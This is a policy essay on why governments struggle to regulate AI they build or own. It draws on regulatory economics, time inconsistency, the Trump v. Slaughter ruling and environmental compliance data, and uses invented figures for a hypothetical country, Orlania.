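Suppose the secret is worth $10 million and λ is 1, so the company wastes half of what it spends on influence. A bonus of $5 million is then enough. If λ is 0.25, the bonus has to be $8 million.

Because bonuses cost taxpayers money, Congress also makes the secret less valuable by giving the company weaker rewards for cutting its costs. Nobody takes a bribe, but the public still bears the burden of preventing one through the bonus, a less efficient company and higher prices. Laffont and Tirole therefore think that attempts to influence regulators are only the smaller, visible part of the problem, and that the rules meant to prevent them are the larger part.

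For an AI regulator, the hidden evidence would be a failed safety test. Laffont and Tirole regard cash bribes as uncommon and list the more usual rewards for hiding evidence: a later job in the industry, friendship, the company's silence about the agency's own failings, and help for politicians who have influence over the agency. Inside a government, a ministry that has a say in an inspector's next promotion or next year's budget can easily provide equivalent rewards. The model's λ, which measures the difficulty of transferring rewards, is then close to zero, so a bonus for reporting the failed test would have to be worth nearly as much as the government gains by hiding it. Few governments pay inspectors any bonus for reporting bad news about the government.

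State ownership is even harder to fit into the top of the model, where Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants the truth because it cares about everyone's welfare. They admit that this is an oversimplification. A cabinet that has promised a national AI model by spring may prefer not to hear that it failed a test, and then nobody in the hierarchy has a reason to reward disclosure. Laffont and Tirole suggest that if no party is benevolent, it may be better to limit the powers of the whole regulatory structure in advance, an idea they pursued in a 1989 companion paper.

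In this model, groups on opposite sides can make things worse rather than cancel each other out. Laffont and Tirole add residents who suffer from the company's pollution. An uninformed Congress orders less production, which reduces pollution, so the residents also gain from Congress's ignorance. The more influence they have, the more the company profits from what Congress doesn't know. This result depends on Congress being unable to close the company. Customers want more production but have no influence, because a group can only pay the agency to stay silent, and silence does not help them.

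Like the customers, people who depend on a government's AI system would usually gain if the test results were published. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that a group can help if it brings its own information. This suggests that outside researchers who can test a government's model would protect its users better than a users' lobby would.

### Goals that are easy to count

An official may also be lenient without any reward or pressure to be. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, considers a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure well. If the employer rewards results on the measurable tasks, the worker shifts effort to them from the others. For example, teachers who are paid according to test scores spend more time on test practice and less on whatever the test misses. The employer may therefore do better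 to offer no reward for results, or to give the tasks to different people.

A digital ministry that both launches a national model and checks its safety has a strong incentive to favor the launch. People can see whether the model came out on time and how many offices use it, but when safety work succeeds, the result is that an accident doesn't happen, which looks the same as good luck. Suppose that moving an engineer from testing to the launch team brings the launch forward by two weeks and raises the chance of a serious failure from 1% to 2%. The minister will notice the earlier launch, but there is a 98% chance that no serious failure will draw attention to the missing tests.

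The legal scholar Eric Biber argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that public agencies with several goals systematically neglect the goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with their main mission. His remedies include giving the neglected goal to a different agency or having an outside agency watch over it.

Regulators of private companies can also have conflicting goals. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which struggled to combine airline safety with promotion of the airline industry. State ownership adds another goal, a return on the investment. If the company is listed, a department that holds its shares and also sets its safety conditions can track that return daily through the share price, but has hardly any measure of safety.

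### Why one agency can rarely command another

A separate agency whose only goal is safety could in principle order the ministry to stop. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal doubted that this works in their 1977 National Affairs essay, *Can the government regulate itself?* They suggested that red tape, inefficiency and the other usual complaints about bureaucracy may matter less than whether one government agency can change the behaviour of another.

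Koppell sets out the four obstacles that they described:

- **Money.** The federal government can threaten to stop paying a private hospital for treating elderly patients. It has no such threat against the hospitals for military veterans, which Congress funds separately.
- **Competing goals.** The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company that the federal government owns, had a worse environmental record than most private utilities, because its mission was to sell cheap electricity to poor Americans. The Boston Housing Authority broke the housing code and pointed to its duty to keep rents low.
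- **Control.** A regulator has no say over another agency's budget, staff or structure.
- **Allies.** An agency under pressure can find friends elsewhere in government, and Wilson and Rachal thought that the separation of powers stopped courts from settling disputes between agencies.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the main federal environmental regulator in the United States, has faced all of these. Davies and Probst (2001), in *Regulating Government*, found no real hierarchy among federal agencies. The president can order one agency to obey another, but each order hurts the president politically, so presidents rarely give one. The agencies also differ greatly in size, and a sum that is large for the EPA is "loose change" for the Department of Defense.

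The EPA cannot sue the Department of Defense. The Supreme Court has accepted since 1949 that one part of the federal government can have a genuine legal dispute with another. But since the Reagan administration, the Justice Department, which acts as lawyer for nearly all federal agencies, has refused to let them sue each other, on the theory that the president alone should settle disputes within the executive branch. An army base that receives an EPA order cannot challenge it in court for the same reason, but some of the officials Davies and Probst consulted still called the EPA "toothless" without the final threat of a lawsuit.

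A national legislature can also protect government agencies from penalties in ways that few companies could secure by lobbying. In 1999, Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, angry about a penalty against an army base in his state, added a clause to the defence budget that stopped the Department of Defense from paying environmental penalties unless Congress specifically approved them.

Davies and Probst also noticed that federal officials often referred to another agency as "we" or "us" in interviews. Most understood the difficulties of fellow officials but had never worked in private business. Davies and Probst suspect this sympathy matters, but think nobody will ever be able to measure how much.

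Koppell doubted that public bodies are harder to regulate than private ones. He objected that Wilson and Rachal had looked only at public bodies, so their examples could not support the comparison. He also argued that cutting off a private hospital's funding is too blunt a threat for officials to use often, and that large companies are at least as good as agencies at finding political allies. He then compared 16 published case studies of regulation, half of them about public bodies. Regulators relied on penalties in 75% of the cases in each group. Courts took an active part in half of the public cases and a quarter of the private ones, the opposite of what Wilson and Rachal's argument implied. Relations were more cooperative in the public cases, which could mean either that regulation worked well or that regulators were too lenient.

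Koppell says that sixteen cases, which he coded himself, cannot settle the question. His result is still a reason not to treat public status as decisive, and the part about courts may matter for AI. If citizens can sue the government over an unsafe or unfair system more easily than they can sue a company, their lawsuits can partly make up for a timid regulator.

### When it pays to break the rule

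Konisky and Teodoro developed a theory from these observations, then tested it on two environmental laws. In their theory, a regulated body obeys a rule if it would lose less by obeying the rule than by breaking it. A regulator punishes a violation if it would lose more by tolerating the violation than by punishing it. They give the argument in words, but it can be written as two inequalities.

The body complies if: T + M < p × (1 − a) × F + D

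The regulator punishes if: L > K + a × L

| Term | Meaning | How it differs for a public body |
|---|---|---|
| T | Direct cost of doing what the rule requires | Same |
| M | Difficulty of raising the money | Higher, because managers must win it from politicians, while a company can often raise its prices |
| p | Chance that the regulator imposes a penalty | Lower |
| a | Chance of overturning the penalty through courts or politicians | Higher |
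| F | Size of the penalty | Same, by assumption |
| D | Other losses, such as customers or share value | Lower, because the body has less competition |
| L | Harm from letting the violation stand | Same, by assumption |
| K | Cost to the regulator of punishing | Higher, because the regulator may depend on the body's services or identify with its managers |

The second inequality includes the last term because, if the violator overturns a penalty, the regulator bears both the cost of trying to impose it and the harm it wanted to prevent.

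Invented figures for Orlania, in millions of euros, show how the terms work together. Repairing the fault in the model costs 3, the fine is 5, and the harm from leaving the fault in place is 10. A private company can easily find the money (M = 0), has a 50% chance of a penalty and a 20% chance of overturning it, and would lose business worth 2 if the fault became known. Breaking the rule would cost it 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 + 2 = 4, which is more than 3, so it repairs the model. If it did not, the regulator would punish it, because punishing the company costs 4 and the harm of 10 is greater than 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.

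The harm of 10 and the fine of 5 are the same as before, but to obey the rule the digital ministry must also ask the cabinet for more money and time. This adds 1 to its loss from obeying, bringing the total to 4. If it breaks the rule, it has a 20% chance of a penalty and a 60% chance of overturning one, and it would lose only 0.5 in other ways. Its expected loss from breaking the rule is 0.2 × 0.4 × 5 + 0.5 = 0.9, so it leaves the fault in place. The regulator would lose 5 by punishing the ministry, and the harm would continue if the penalty were overturned. Its expected loss from punishing is therefore 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11, compared with 10 from doing nothing, so it lets the matter go.

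In this example, a bigger fine alone does not change the outcome, because breaking the rule would cost the ministry only 1.7 even if the fine tripled. The most useful change is to make penalties harder to overturn. If the ministry's chance of overturning one fell to the company's 20%, the regulator would compare 10 with 7 and punish the ministry. If a penalty then became as likely for the ministry as for the company, a fine of 10 would be enough to make the ministry obey, but a fine of 5 would not. Other figures would give other results, but the fine would still be multiplied by p and (1 − a), so a large fine has little effect on a body that expects to escape it.

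A public body that loses to a regulator may be able to get the legislature to exempt it. The TVA lost its dispute over the Tellico Dam to environmental regulators and then in the courts, but finally got Congress to exempt the dam. Fines are an odd punishment for a public body because they take money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect. A regulator also can't threaten to close a public body, as it can a private company. Konisky and Teodoro remark that the EPA could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

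Two of the assumptions fit AI badly. The theory assumes the regulator knows exactly who is breaking the rules, but an AI regulator has to discover a model's faults by testing, often with the developer's help. Laffont and Tirole's hidden report would add to everything in the table. The theory also assumes that tolerating a violation does the same harm whether the violator is public or private. A government might suffer more politically for letting its own model fail in a hospital than for letting a company's model fail there, which would be a reason to be stricter with its own. But it would suffer only if people found out, so it would also have a reason to hide the failure.

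A company in which the state owns a few shares falls between the two types. It still has customers and competitors and can still raise its prices, so its reasons to obey are much the same as before. The regulator's position does change, because the company has a new ally in government and punishing it costs the government money.

### What a 5% stake would cost the state

Suppose a developer on the scale of OpenAI is valued at $852 billion and the state holds 5%, the share that OpenAI reportedly discussed. The state's stake is worth $42.6 billion. A safety rule that cuts the company's value by 10% would cost shareholders $85.2 billion in total, including $4.26 billion for the state.

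But the United States already takes 21% of the company's profits in tax. If the market value of $852 billion is what remains after tax, the value before tax is 852 ÷ 0.79, or about $1,078 billion. The government's 21% is then worth about $226 billion, more than five times the value of the stake. A 5% stake adds 5% of the remaining 79%, or just under 4%, so the government's total share rises from 21% to about 25% of the pre-tax value.

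| State's shareholding | State's share of pre-tax value | State's loss if the company's value falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | $22.6 billion |
| 5% | About 25% | $26.9 billion |
| 50% | About 60% | $65.2 billion |

The calculation assumes that the company's value is the value of its future profits, that all of those profits are taxable at 21% with no deductions or credits, and that the rule reduces every year's profit in the same proportion. It ignores taxes on dividends and wages, as well as any harm the rule would prevent, some of which the state would otherwise pay for. AI developers deduct heavy early losses, so the tax claim is probably worth less than 21%, which would make the stake a larger part of the government's interest.

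On these figures, a 5% stake increases what the government loses from a strict rule by less than a fifth. The government spends about $7 trillion a year, so the $4.26 billion equals roughly five hours of spending. Anyone who worries about a 5% stake only because of the money should worry far more about the corporate tax, yet few people think that regulators are soft on companies because companies pay tax.

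Unlike tax revenue, which gives the government a reason to be too lenient with the whole industry, a stake in one company gives it a reason to treat that company better than its rivals. Suppose the rule delays only this developer's new model, and its customers move to an American competitor that earns the same profit from them. The government collects the same tax but still loses $4.26 billion on its shares. If regulators delayed the competitor's model instead and its customers moved to this developer, the shares would gain value.

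Officials also have a stronger reason to care about a loss on a shareholding than about lost tax. The tax that a particular company pays goes into general revenue, and no official is responsible for it. A shareholding usually has a minister who announced it and a department that manages it, and anyone can look up whether it has made money. Stigler's point about concentrated interests applies here, except that the small group with a strong reason to care is made up of officials. The department that manages the shareholding can also regulate the company, as with Intel and export controls.

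Visible state ownership can also discourage favouritism. Journalists, competitors and legislators know to look for favouritism towards a company that the state part-owns, and they can compare its treatment with that of its rivals. An inspector who knows this might go to great lengths to seem fair. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, but it probably depends on whether the regulator has to publish its decisions and reasons.

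### Would public ownership make regulation less necessary?

Some people think the state should own more of the industry because private owners cannot be trusted with it. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made the economic version of this argument in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). They argue that no contract can describe every aspect of quality, so a private contractor that keeps whatever it saves will cut costs even where quality suffers in ways the contract does not cover. A public manager keeps little of the saving and so has less reason to make the cut, but also less reason to find improvements. They applied this to prisons, where a contractor can save money by hiring cheaper, less experienced guards. Their case for public ownership is strongest where cost-cutting seriously damages quality that a contract cannot protect and where innovation matters little.

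The first condition fits frontier AI well. Nobody can specify in advance every test a careful developer should run, and a company racing its rivals gains by skipping tests that nobody required. The second condition fits badly, since innovation is the main reason anyone pays for frontier models. Safety also depends on new methods, which the public manager in this theory has little reason to invent.

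Several proposals rest on something like this argument. The journalist Ezra Klein has suggested a "public option", a government model that would compete with private ones. Chivers notes that Senator Sanders wants the public to own half of each leading AI company and receive the dividends. Todd Tucker, who has written in favour of public equity with Elizabeth Wilkins, argued in an exchange quoted in *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) that the main benefit would be "greater democratic control" of the technology rather than the money.

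These proposals would change the profit motive to different degrees. A 5% stake leaves it intact, since private investors hold the other 95%, and gives the state an interest in profits too. A 50% stake with board seats would give the public a say, but the company would still have rivals and private shareholders. The public would also benefit directly from its profits through dividends, so voters who receive a cheque from AI companies every year may oppose regulation that would reduce their payments. Only a public model with no shareholders and no need to earn money would remove the profit motive.

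Removing private shareholders would not remove the pressure to cut corners. The TVA had none, but its purpose was to supply cheap electricity, and pollution control made electricity more expensive. A national AI laboratory would have its own pressures, such as a launch date, a foreign rival or a promise to the health service. Chicago Booth's *The Limits of What the State Can—and Should—Do for the Economy* argues that civil servants face much greater penalties for failure than rewards for success. That offers some hope because it ought to make them cautious, but it also makes them reluctant to admit failure. The same article argues that political leaders cannot control how detailed economic tasks are done, whether by an agency or a regulated company. If so, public ownership would make ministers responsible for a model without giving them much knowledge of it.

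Critics of public AI also doubt that the government could do it well. In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), Jeremy Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours free markets, argues that a government model would be out of date before it was finished. He also fears that whoever held power would influence which sources and values went into it. His prediction of failure may be too confident, since governments can hire contractors and adapt models that others have published. His worry about political influence is stronger, and an impartial regulator would need to check the model for it. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* doubts that a few government experts making complicated decisions without much transparency would amount to democratic control. It prefers comprehensive regulation of private AI companies, although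 its writer is usually sceptical of regulation.

A more modest public model could help regulators even if it never replaced a private one. Wilson and Richardson recall in *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation* that supporters of public power companies wanted them partly as a "yardstick" for judging whether private companies' prices were reasonable. A public AI laboratory could similarly show how much thorough testing costs and how long it takes, making it harder for a company to claim that a rule was impossible to follow. The comparison would work only if the public laboratory had to follow the rule too.

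Wilson and Rachal concluded that people who want more regulation may have to leave day-to-day management in private hands, because large public enterprises and widespread regulation "may be incompatible". Koppell showed that their evidence was too thin for so general a claim. But their reasoning applies with some force to Sanders's plan, which would give the state a stake in every major American developer.

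## Can a state bind itself to rules about its own AI?

A government that knows it will be tempted to favour its own models can promise to treat them like anyone else's. Rival states, private competitors and citizens might behave differently if they believed the promise. But the same government will later decide whether to keep the promise, and by then breaking it may look like the better choice.

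### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but if people do, the best response is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. A government can announce that it will never build the dams, but people can work out that it will change its mind once enough families live there. So they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Unless a law forbids building on the plain, the government does the sensible thing at each stage and still gets the outcome it wanted to avoid.

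Patents raise the same difficulty. Once someone has invented a drug, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, but a government that allowed this would get fewer inventions afterwards.

In the formal version there are two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. Everyone agrees on a measure of how well society does, S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). The public's first decision depends partly on the policy it expects later, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), and its second decision is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as settled and chooses the π₂ for which

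∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0

If it could fix π₂ at the beginning, it would also count the effect of that policy on x₁, and would choose the π₂ for which

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The two choices are the same only if the last term is zero, which means either that people ignore future policy when they first act or that their first actions don't matter. On the flood plain, x₁ is building a house and π₂ is building a dam, and neither condition holds.

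The policymakers in this model share the public's goals and consider the whole future. They still go wrong because people have already acted on their expectations by the time the policymakers choose, and nothing makes a later official consider how those expectations shaped what people did. Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation. A government free to choose the inflation rate month by month ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment, because people anticipate it. This result became a standard argument for independent central banks.

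### A promise to halt a model

Suppose Orlania is about to test its national model while a rival country builds one too. Orlania promises to halt its model if it fails the safety test. If the rival believes this promise, it will accept the same limit, which is worth 5 to Orlania. The model has a 50% chance of failing. If it fails, Orlania would lose 6 by halting it, in services, prestige and wasted spending, or 4 in expected harm by launching it anyway.

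Without the promise, Orlania would launch whatever the test result. Keeping the promise leaves it 2 worse off when the model fails the test and makes no difference when the model passes, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Orlania gains 5 in return, so making the promise leaves it better off by 4.

Then the test fails. The rival has already accepted the limit, so Orlania keeps its gain of 5 whatever it does next. It would lose 4 by launching and 6 by halting, so it launches. A rival that can foresee this will refuse the limit, and Orlania loses a bargain worth 4 because nobody can trust it to keep its side. The rival has good reason to be suspicious, since Orlania would gain 5 instead of 4 by fooling it.

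Now suppose an independent regulator has the power to block the launch, and let c be the government's loss from overriding it, for example through a public row, a difficult vote in parliament or a defeat in court. Orlania then loses 4 + c if it launches after a failed test. It halts only if that loss is more than 6, so c must be greater than 2.

| Price of overriding the regulator (c) | Cost of launching after a failed test | What Orlania does after a failed test | Does a well-informed rival accept the limit? | Orlania's expected gain from promising |
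|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no regulator) | 4 | Launches | No | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | Launches | No | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | Halts | Yes | 4 |

In this example, a regulator that the government can override for a penalty of 1 is no more useful than having no regulator. If the penalty is 3, the government halts the model instead of overriding the regulator, so it never incurs the penalty. The figures are invented, and the 4 covers only the harm that the government expects to answer for. If its citizens would suffer more than that, they have a stronger interest in a high c than their government does.

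### Making a promise expensive to break

Constitutions are the oldest way to make it harder for a state to break its own rules. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, studies England before and after the revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had forced people to lend them money and repaid it late or not at all. After the revolution, the crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which suggests that lenders had begun to trust the state. Economic historians still dispute how much of the later fall in interest rates came from the constitutional settlement, but the case shows that a government can gain by giving up power.

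Governments more often hand the decision to someone with less reason to break the promise. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in the 1990s that this works only if the delegate's aims differ from the government's. An agent should usually share the minister's goals, but a minister who wants others to believe a promise needs an agent who will refuse a later request to break it. Orlania's inspectors are unsuited to this role because they report through their director to the minister.

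In a 2002 article on delegation to independent agencies, Fabrizio Gilardi found support for this account in Western Europe. Governments there gave regulators more formal independence in fields where they most needed to reassure investors. This finding helps explain why governments delegate, but it is weaker evidence that delegation works. It also suggests that a government building an AI model with public money lacks one of the main reasons to create an independent regulator, because it has no private investors to reassure.

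An independent agency may not be enough to bind a state to its rules. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller (1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They concluded that investors could rely on a regulator only where rules limited its discretion, the rules were hard to change, and someone, usually a court, enforced them. Countries where one party could easily rewrite the law sometimes put the rules into the company's licence instead, so that the government could not change them without the company's consent. This would work badly for a model that a ministry builds, because the government would be on both sides of the licence.

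### Why governments may still break promises about AI

A government that wants to launch a model that failed its tests can lower c by changing the law, dismissing the officials, classifying the results, or claiming a national security exemption, which many AI laws already contain. It can also argue, sometimes correctly, that circumstances have changed.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the fullest treatment of the problem. It examines whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it got such AI long before they did. This is a much larger promise than a promise to halt an unsafe model, but two of the difficulties the paper identifies apply to both.

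One difficulty is that AI might change how much a penalty hurts. A sum that would deter a government today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer, and a state that no longer needs its allies has less to fear from their anger. This is called the power shift problem. In Orlania's case, c might be 3 when the state makes the promise and 1 when the promise is tested. The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a government's aims can change, either because new people take office or the same people become more ambitious as their power grows. Standard theories of how states signal their intentions assume that these aims stay fixed.

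Patell and Guest also explain how American law lets the executive act before Congress can object. The president normally has to inform the intelligence committees of Congress before a covert action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may inform only eight congressional leaders. In some cases, the president may give no advance notice and inform the committees "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define, so Congress could remain uninformed indefinitely. Officials can also avoid a legal limit by interpreting it narrowly. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities", so the law that ends unauthorised hostilities after 60 days did not apply.

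A failed safety test is even easier to hide than an air strike. Suppose overriding the regulator would mean a loss of 5 for the government if the public found out, but there is only a 30% chance of that. The expected loss is 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2 from launching, so the government launches.

Rivalry raises the cost of halting. If a foreign competitor is close behind and halting would cost Orlania 10 instead of 6, then c must be greater than 6. The promise is still worth making, because its expected cost is now 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the gain is 5. But a regulator strong enough before may now fail.

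In *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the United States has brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, under direct government control. She warns that if safety tests are inconclusive, the project may accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that an adversary will overtake it. She takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but she sees one advantage in it. Private laboratories have an incentive to relax their safety rules when a competitor does. A single project could set one list of conditions for pausing without worrying about domestic competitors, though it would still face foreign ones.

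How much the race abroad matters depends on whether the states are still cooperating. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) accepts that American and Chinese national programmes could bypass a voluntary regulator. It plays down this danger, arguing that the two states already treat AI as a contest and are not cooperating. That is little comfort, because in Orlania's terms the gain of 5 is already lost. The paper gives more weight to the risk that a government could use money, pressure or protection from lawsuits to get private laboratories in its own country to ignore the regulator.

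A national project may make cooperation less likely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that other states may fear that a country will use such a project against their security and prosperity. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, describes the result as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which states increase competition by arming themselves against it. Borrowing from central banking, he proposes that governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5%, into endowments for public-interest AI, with governing rules that protect the endowments from short-term political pressure. Such an endowment might keep some research out of the competition between states, but it would have no authority over the models that remained part of it.

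### What has held governments to their promises

Some writers think the problem is close to insoluble. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claimed in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest, who quote this claim, disagree, mainly because a rival does not need certainty. It may doubt that decisive AI weapons are possible, or that the United States would want to use them, and a modest increase in its confidence could be enough to keep the peace.

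The same holds for Orlania. Suppose the rival would gain 3 from accepting the limit if Orlania is trustworthy and lose 2 if it isn't. The rival should accept if it thinks the chance that Orlania is trustworthy is above 40%, since 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2. Orlania's institutions then have to be good enough to raise the rival's estimate above 40%, which is much easier than proving that Orlania is trustworthy.

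Concern for its reputation can help keep a government to its promises. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which found that voters' disapproval can make a government's reassurances to other countries believable. But they doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters would probably be more likely to punish a broken promise about safety, because they themselves would be using the failed model in hospitals and tax offices. However, they can do so only at an election, and only if they know about the test. The winners of an election may also feel no obligation to keep their opponents' promises.

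Ongoing cooperation is a better safeguard than cooperation that the rival grants once. Suppose the rival's restraint is worth 1 a year to Orlania for five years, instead of 5 at once, and the test fails after the first year. Launching would save Orlania 2 but risk the remaining 4, so it keeps its promise without any regulator if the chance that the rival finds out is above one half.

This is why treaties on dangerous technology depend so heavily on inspection. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a system in which governments would keep all large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that could undermine the limits. A government under such a system would find it hard to train a forbidden model in secret. The paper aims to keep the system possible for later, so that major governments could impose it if they came to believe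 that further development was too dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the US government to set up a project in one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories to develop ways to verify an international agreement. Without that work, a state that decided to stop could not show others that it had.

Patell and Guest also consider stronger commitment devices. The United States could place a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The right amount is hard to choose, because a small deposit would not deter a government that expected to gain enormously from breaking its promise, and no government would agree to a very large one. Patell and Guest admit that such ideas are far outside current policy.

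The historical evidence is mixed. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than winning a war with the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union could retaliate and could count missiles by satellite, whereas the rivals of a state with a long lead in AI and a secret model could neither retaliate nor check what it had built. Legislatures have been less reliable at imposing limits. Patell and Guest list three bills, from 2014, 2021 and 2023, that would have strengthened Congress's control over decisions to use force, and Congress passed none of them.

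### Trump v. Slaughter

In the United States, Congress long made some agencies hard to override by putting them under commissions whose members served fixed terms, and by letting the president dismiss those members only for a good reason. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed most of the legal basis for this method.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition laws. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered her reinstatement.

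The Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss those who exercise it on his behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, and Roberts counted all three as executive power. The majority also overruled Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 decision that upheld limits on firing FTC commissioners. Congress had relied on that decision to create dozens of similar agencies.

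Roberts also argued that independence weakens accountability, because officials who are free of the president become more dependent on Congress and voters no longer know whom to blame. This argument has some force for government AI. If a president can dismiss the regulator, everyone knows who is responsible when an unsafe federal model goes into service. But voters can act on that knowledge only every four years, and a president in a second term will not face them again. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought Congress had chosen independence to stop presidents from using regulators against their enemies or to favour their allies. She added that fixed terms and seats for both parties mean little if a president can fire whoever objects, and she named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies the ruling probably affects.

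On the same day, the Court reached a different result for the Federal Reserve in Trump v. Cook, keeping Trump from dismissing one of its governors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the decision upheld the governors' legal protection because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reads it as a narrower ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. On either reading, a new AI regulator could not easily claim the exception, since it would have no comparable history.

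The decision changes little for the officials who supervise AI companies now, because the president could already dismiss the commerce secretary and his staff. It mainly limits Congress's ability to create an independent AI regulator. If Congress created an AI commission that wrote rules, punished violations and went to court, the president could probably fire its members at will, including for ruling against a federal model or a company in which the government held shares. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, published nine months before the ruling, has this weakness. She wanted Congress to create a board of technical experts, modeled most closely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with binding power over a government AGI project. The board would have to approve each major step by a supermajority, but a president could now replace the members who voted no.

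The ruling would probably also apply to a board that supervised only the government's own project. A lawyer could argue that it doesn't, because Roberts wrote mainly about agencies that act against private parties, but running a federal project is even more plainly the president's business than policing companies.

Congress can still discourage a president from dismissing regulators. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can require a minimum number of members before an agency acts, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party, and that the Senate can refuse to confirm replacements. How well these measures would work for AI depends on what happens when the agency cannot act. If a model needs the commission's approval before launch, a president who fires too many members leaves the commission unable to approve it, and the model cannot launch. If a model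 may launch unless the commission objects, the same dismissals leave the commission unable to stop it. A minimum-number rule would therefore raise c in the first system and lower it in the second.

The ruling may also allow an independent tester. The Supreme Court distinguished enforcement from powers that only investigate and inform, which may not count as executive. Congress could perhaps create a body that tests federal models and reports the results to Congress, and protect its head from removal. That body could not stop a launch. It would make launching a model that failed its tests harder only if it could publish the failure or if Congress was willing to act on it.

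## Do governments break their own rules more often, and are they punished less?

American environmental records suggest that public bodies break some rules more often than private companies, and that regulators fine them less. The gaps are small and vary with the rule and the size of the facility. The fullest evidence comes from Konisky and Teodoro, who tested their theory that public bodies lose more than companies by obeying a rule and less by breaking it.

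### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro chose two laws under which governments and companies do the same work. A city hospital and a private hospital need much the same heat and power, so a difference in their pollution records probably doesn't come from what they do. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants, 11% of them public, and 1,009 hospitals, 18% of them public. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of the utilities.

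Konisky and Teodoro counted two kinds of air violation. A facility was in general noncompliance if it broke any rule during the year, including procedural rules. It was a high-priority violator if it failed, often persistently, to meet its main duties, usually the pollution limits. They also counted two kinds of water violation. A utility committed a health violation if its water contained too much of a contaminant or it skipped a required treatment, and a monitoring violation if it failed to take, analyse or report its samples properly. They consider monitoring violations the better test of ownership, because a utility's managers control its sampling but may not be to blame for a dirty river.

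Their statistical models controlled for differences between states and years, each facility's past violations and past treatment by regulators, and the income, unemployment and racial make-up of its county. The air models also controlled for facility size, and the water models for water source.

| Outcome | Public bodies compared with private ones | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| General air noncompliance | 9% more likely (about one percentage point) | Yes |
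| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely (about one percentage point) | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations in drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for an air violation | 20% less likely (about five percentage points) | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

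In an average year, roughly 110 out of 1,000 power plants and hospitals broke the air rules. On these estimates, about ten more would do so if all 1,000 were public instead of private. That is a real difference, but a regulator could infer very little from ownership alone about whether a facility obeyed the law.

The water gaps are larger than they look in the table. Konisky and Teodoro calculated the gap for a typical Colorado utility, for which their model predicts few violations, and then divided it by the average for all utilities. Their coefficients imply that a public utility commits about 60% more health violations and 70% more monitoring violations than a private one with the same characteristics. Both calculations are correct, but only the second measures the gap against a comparable private utility.

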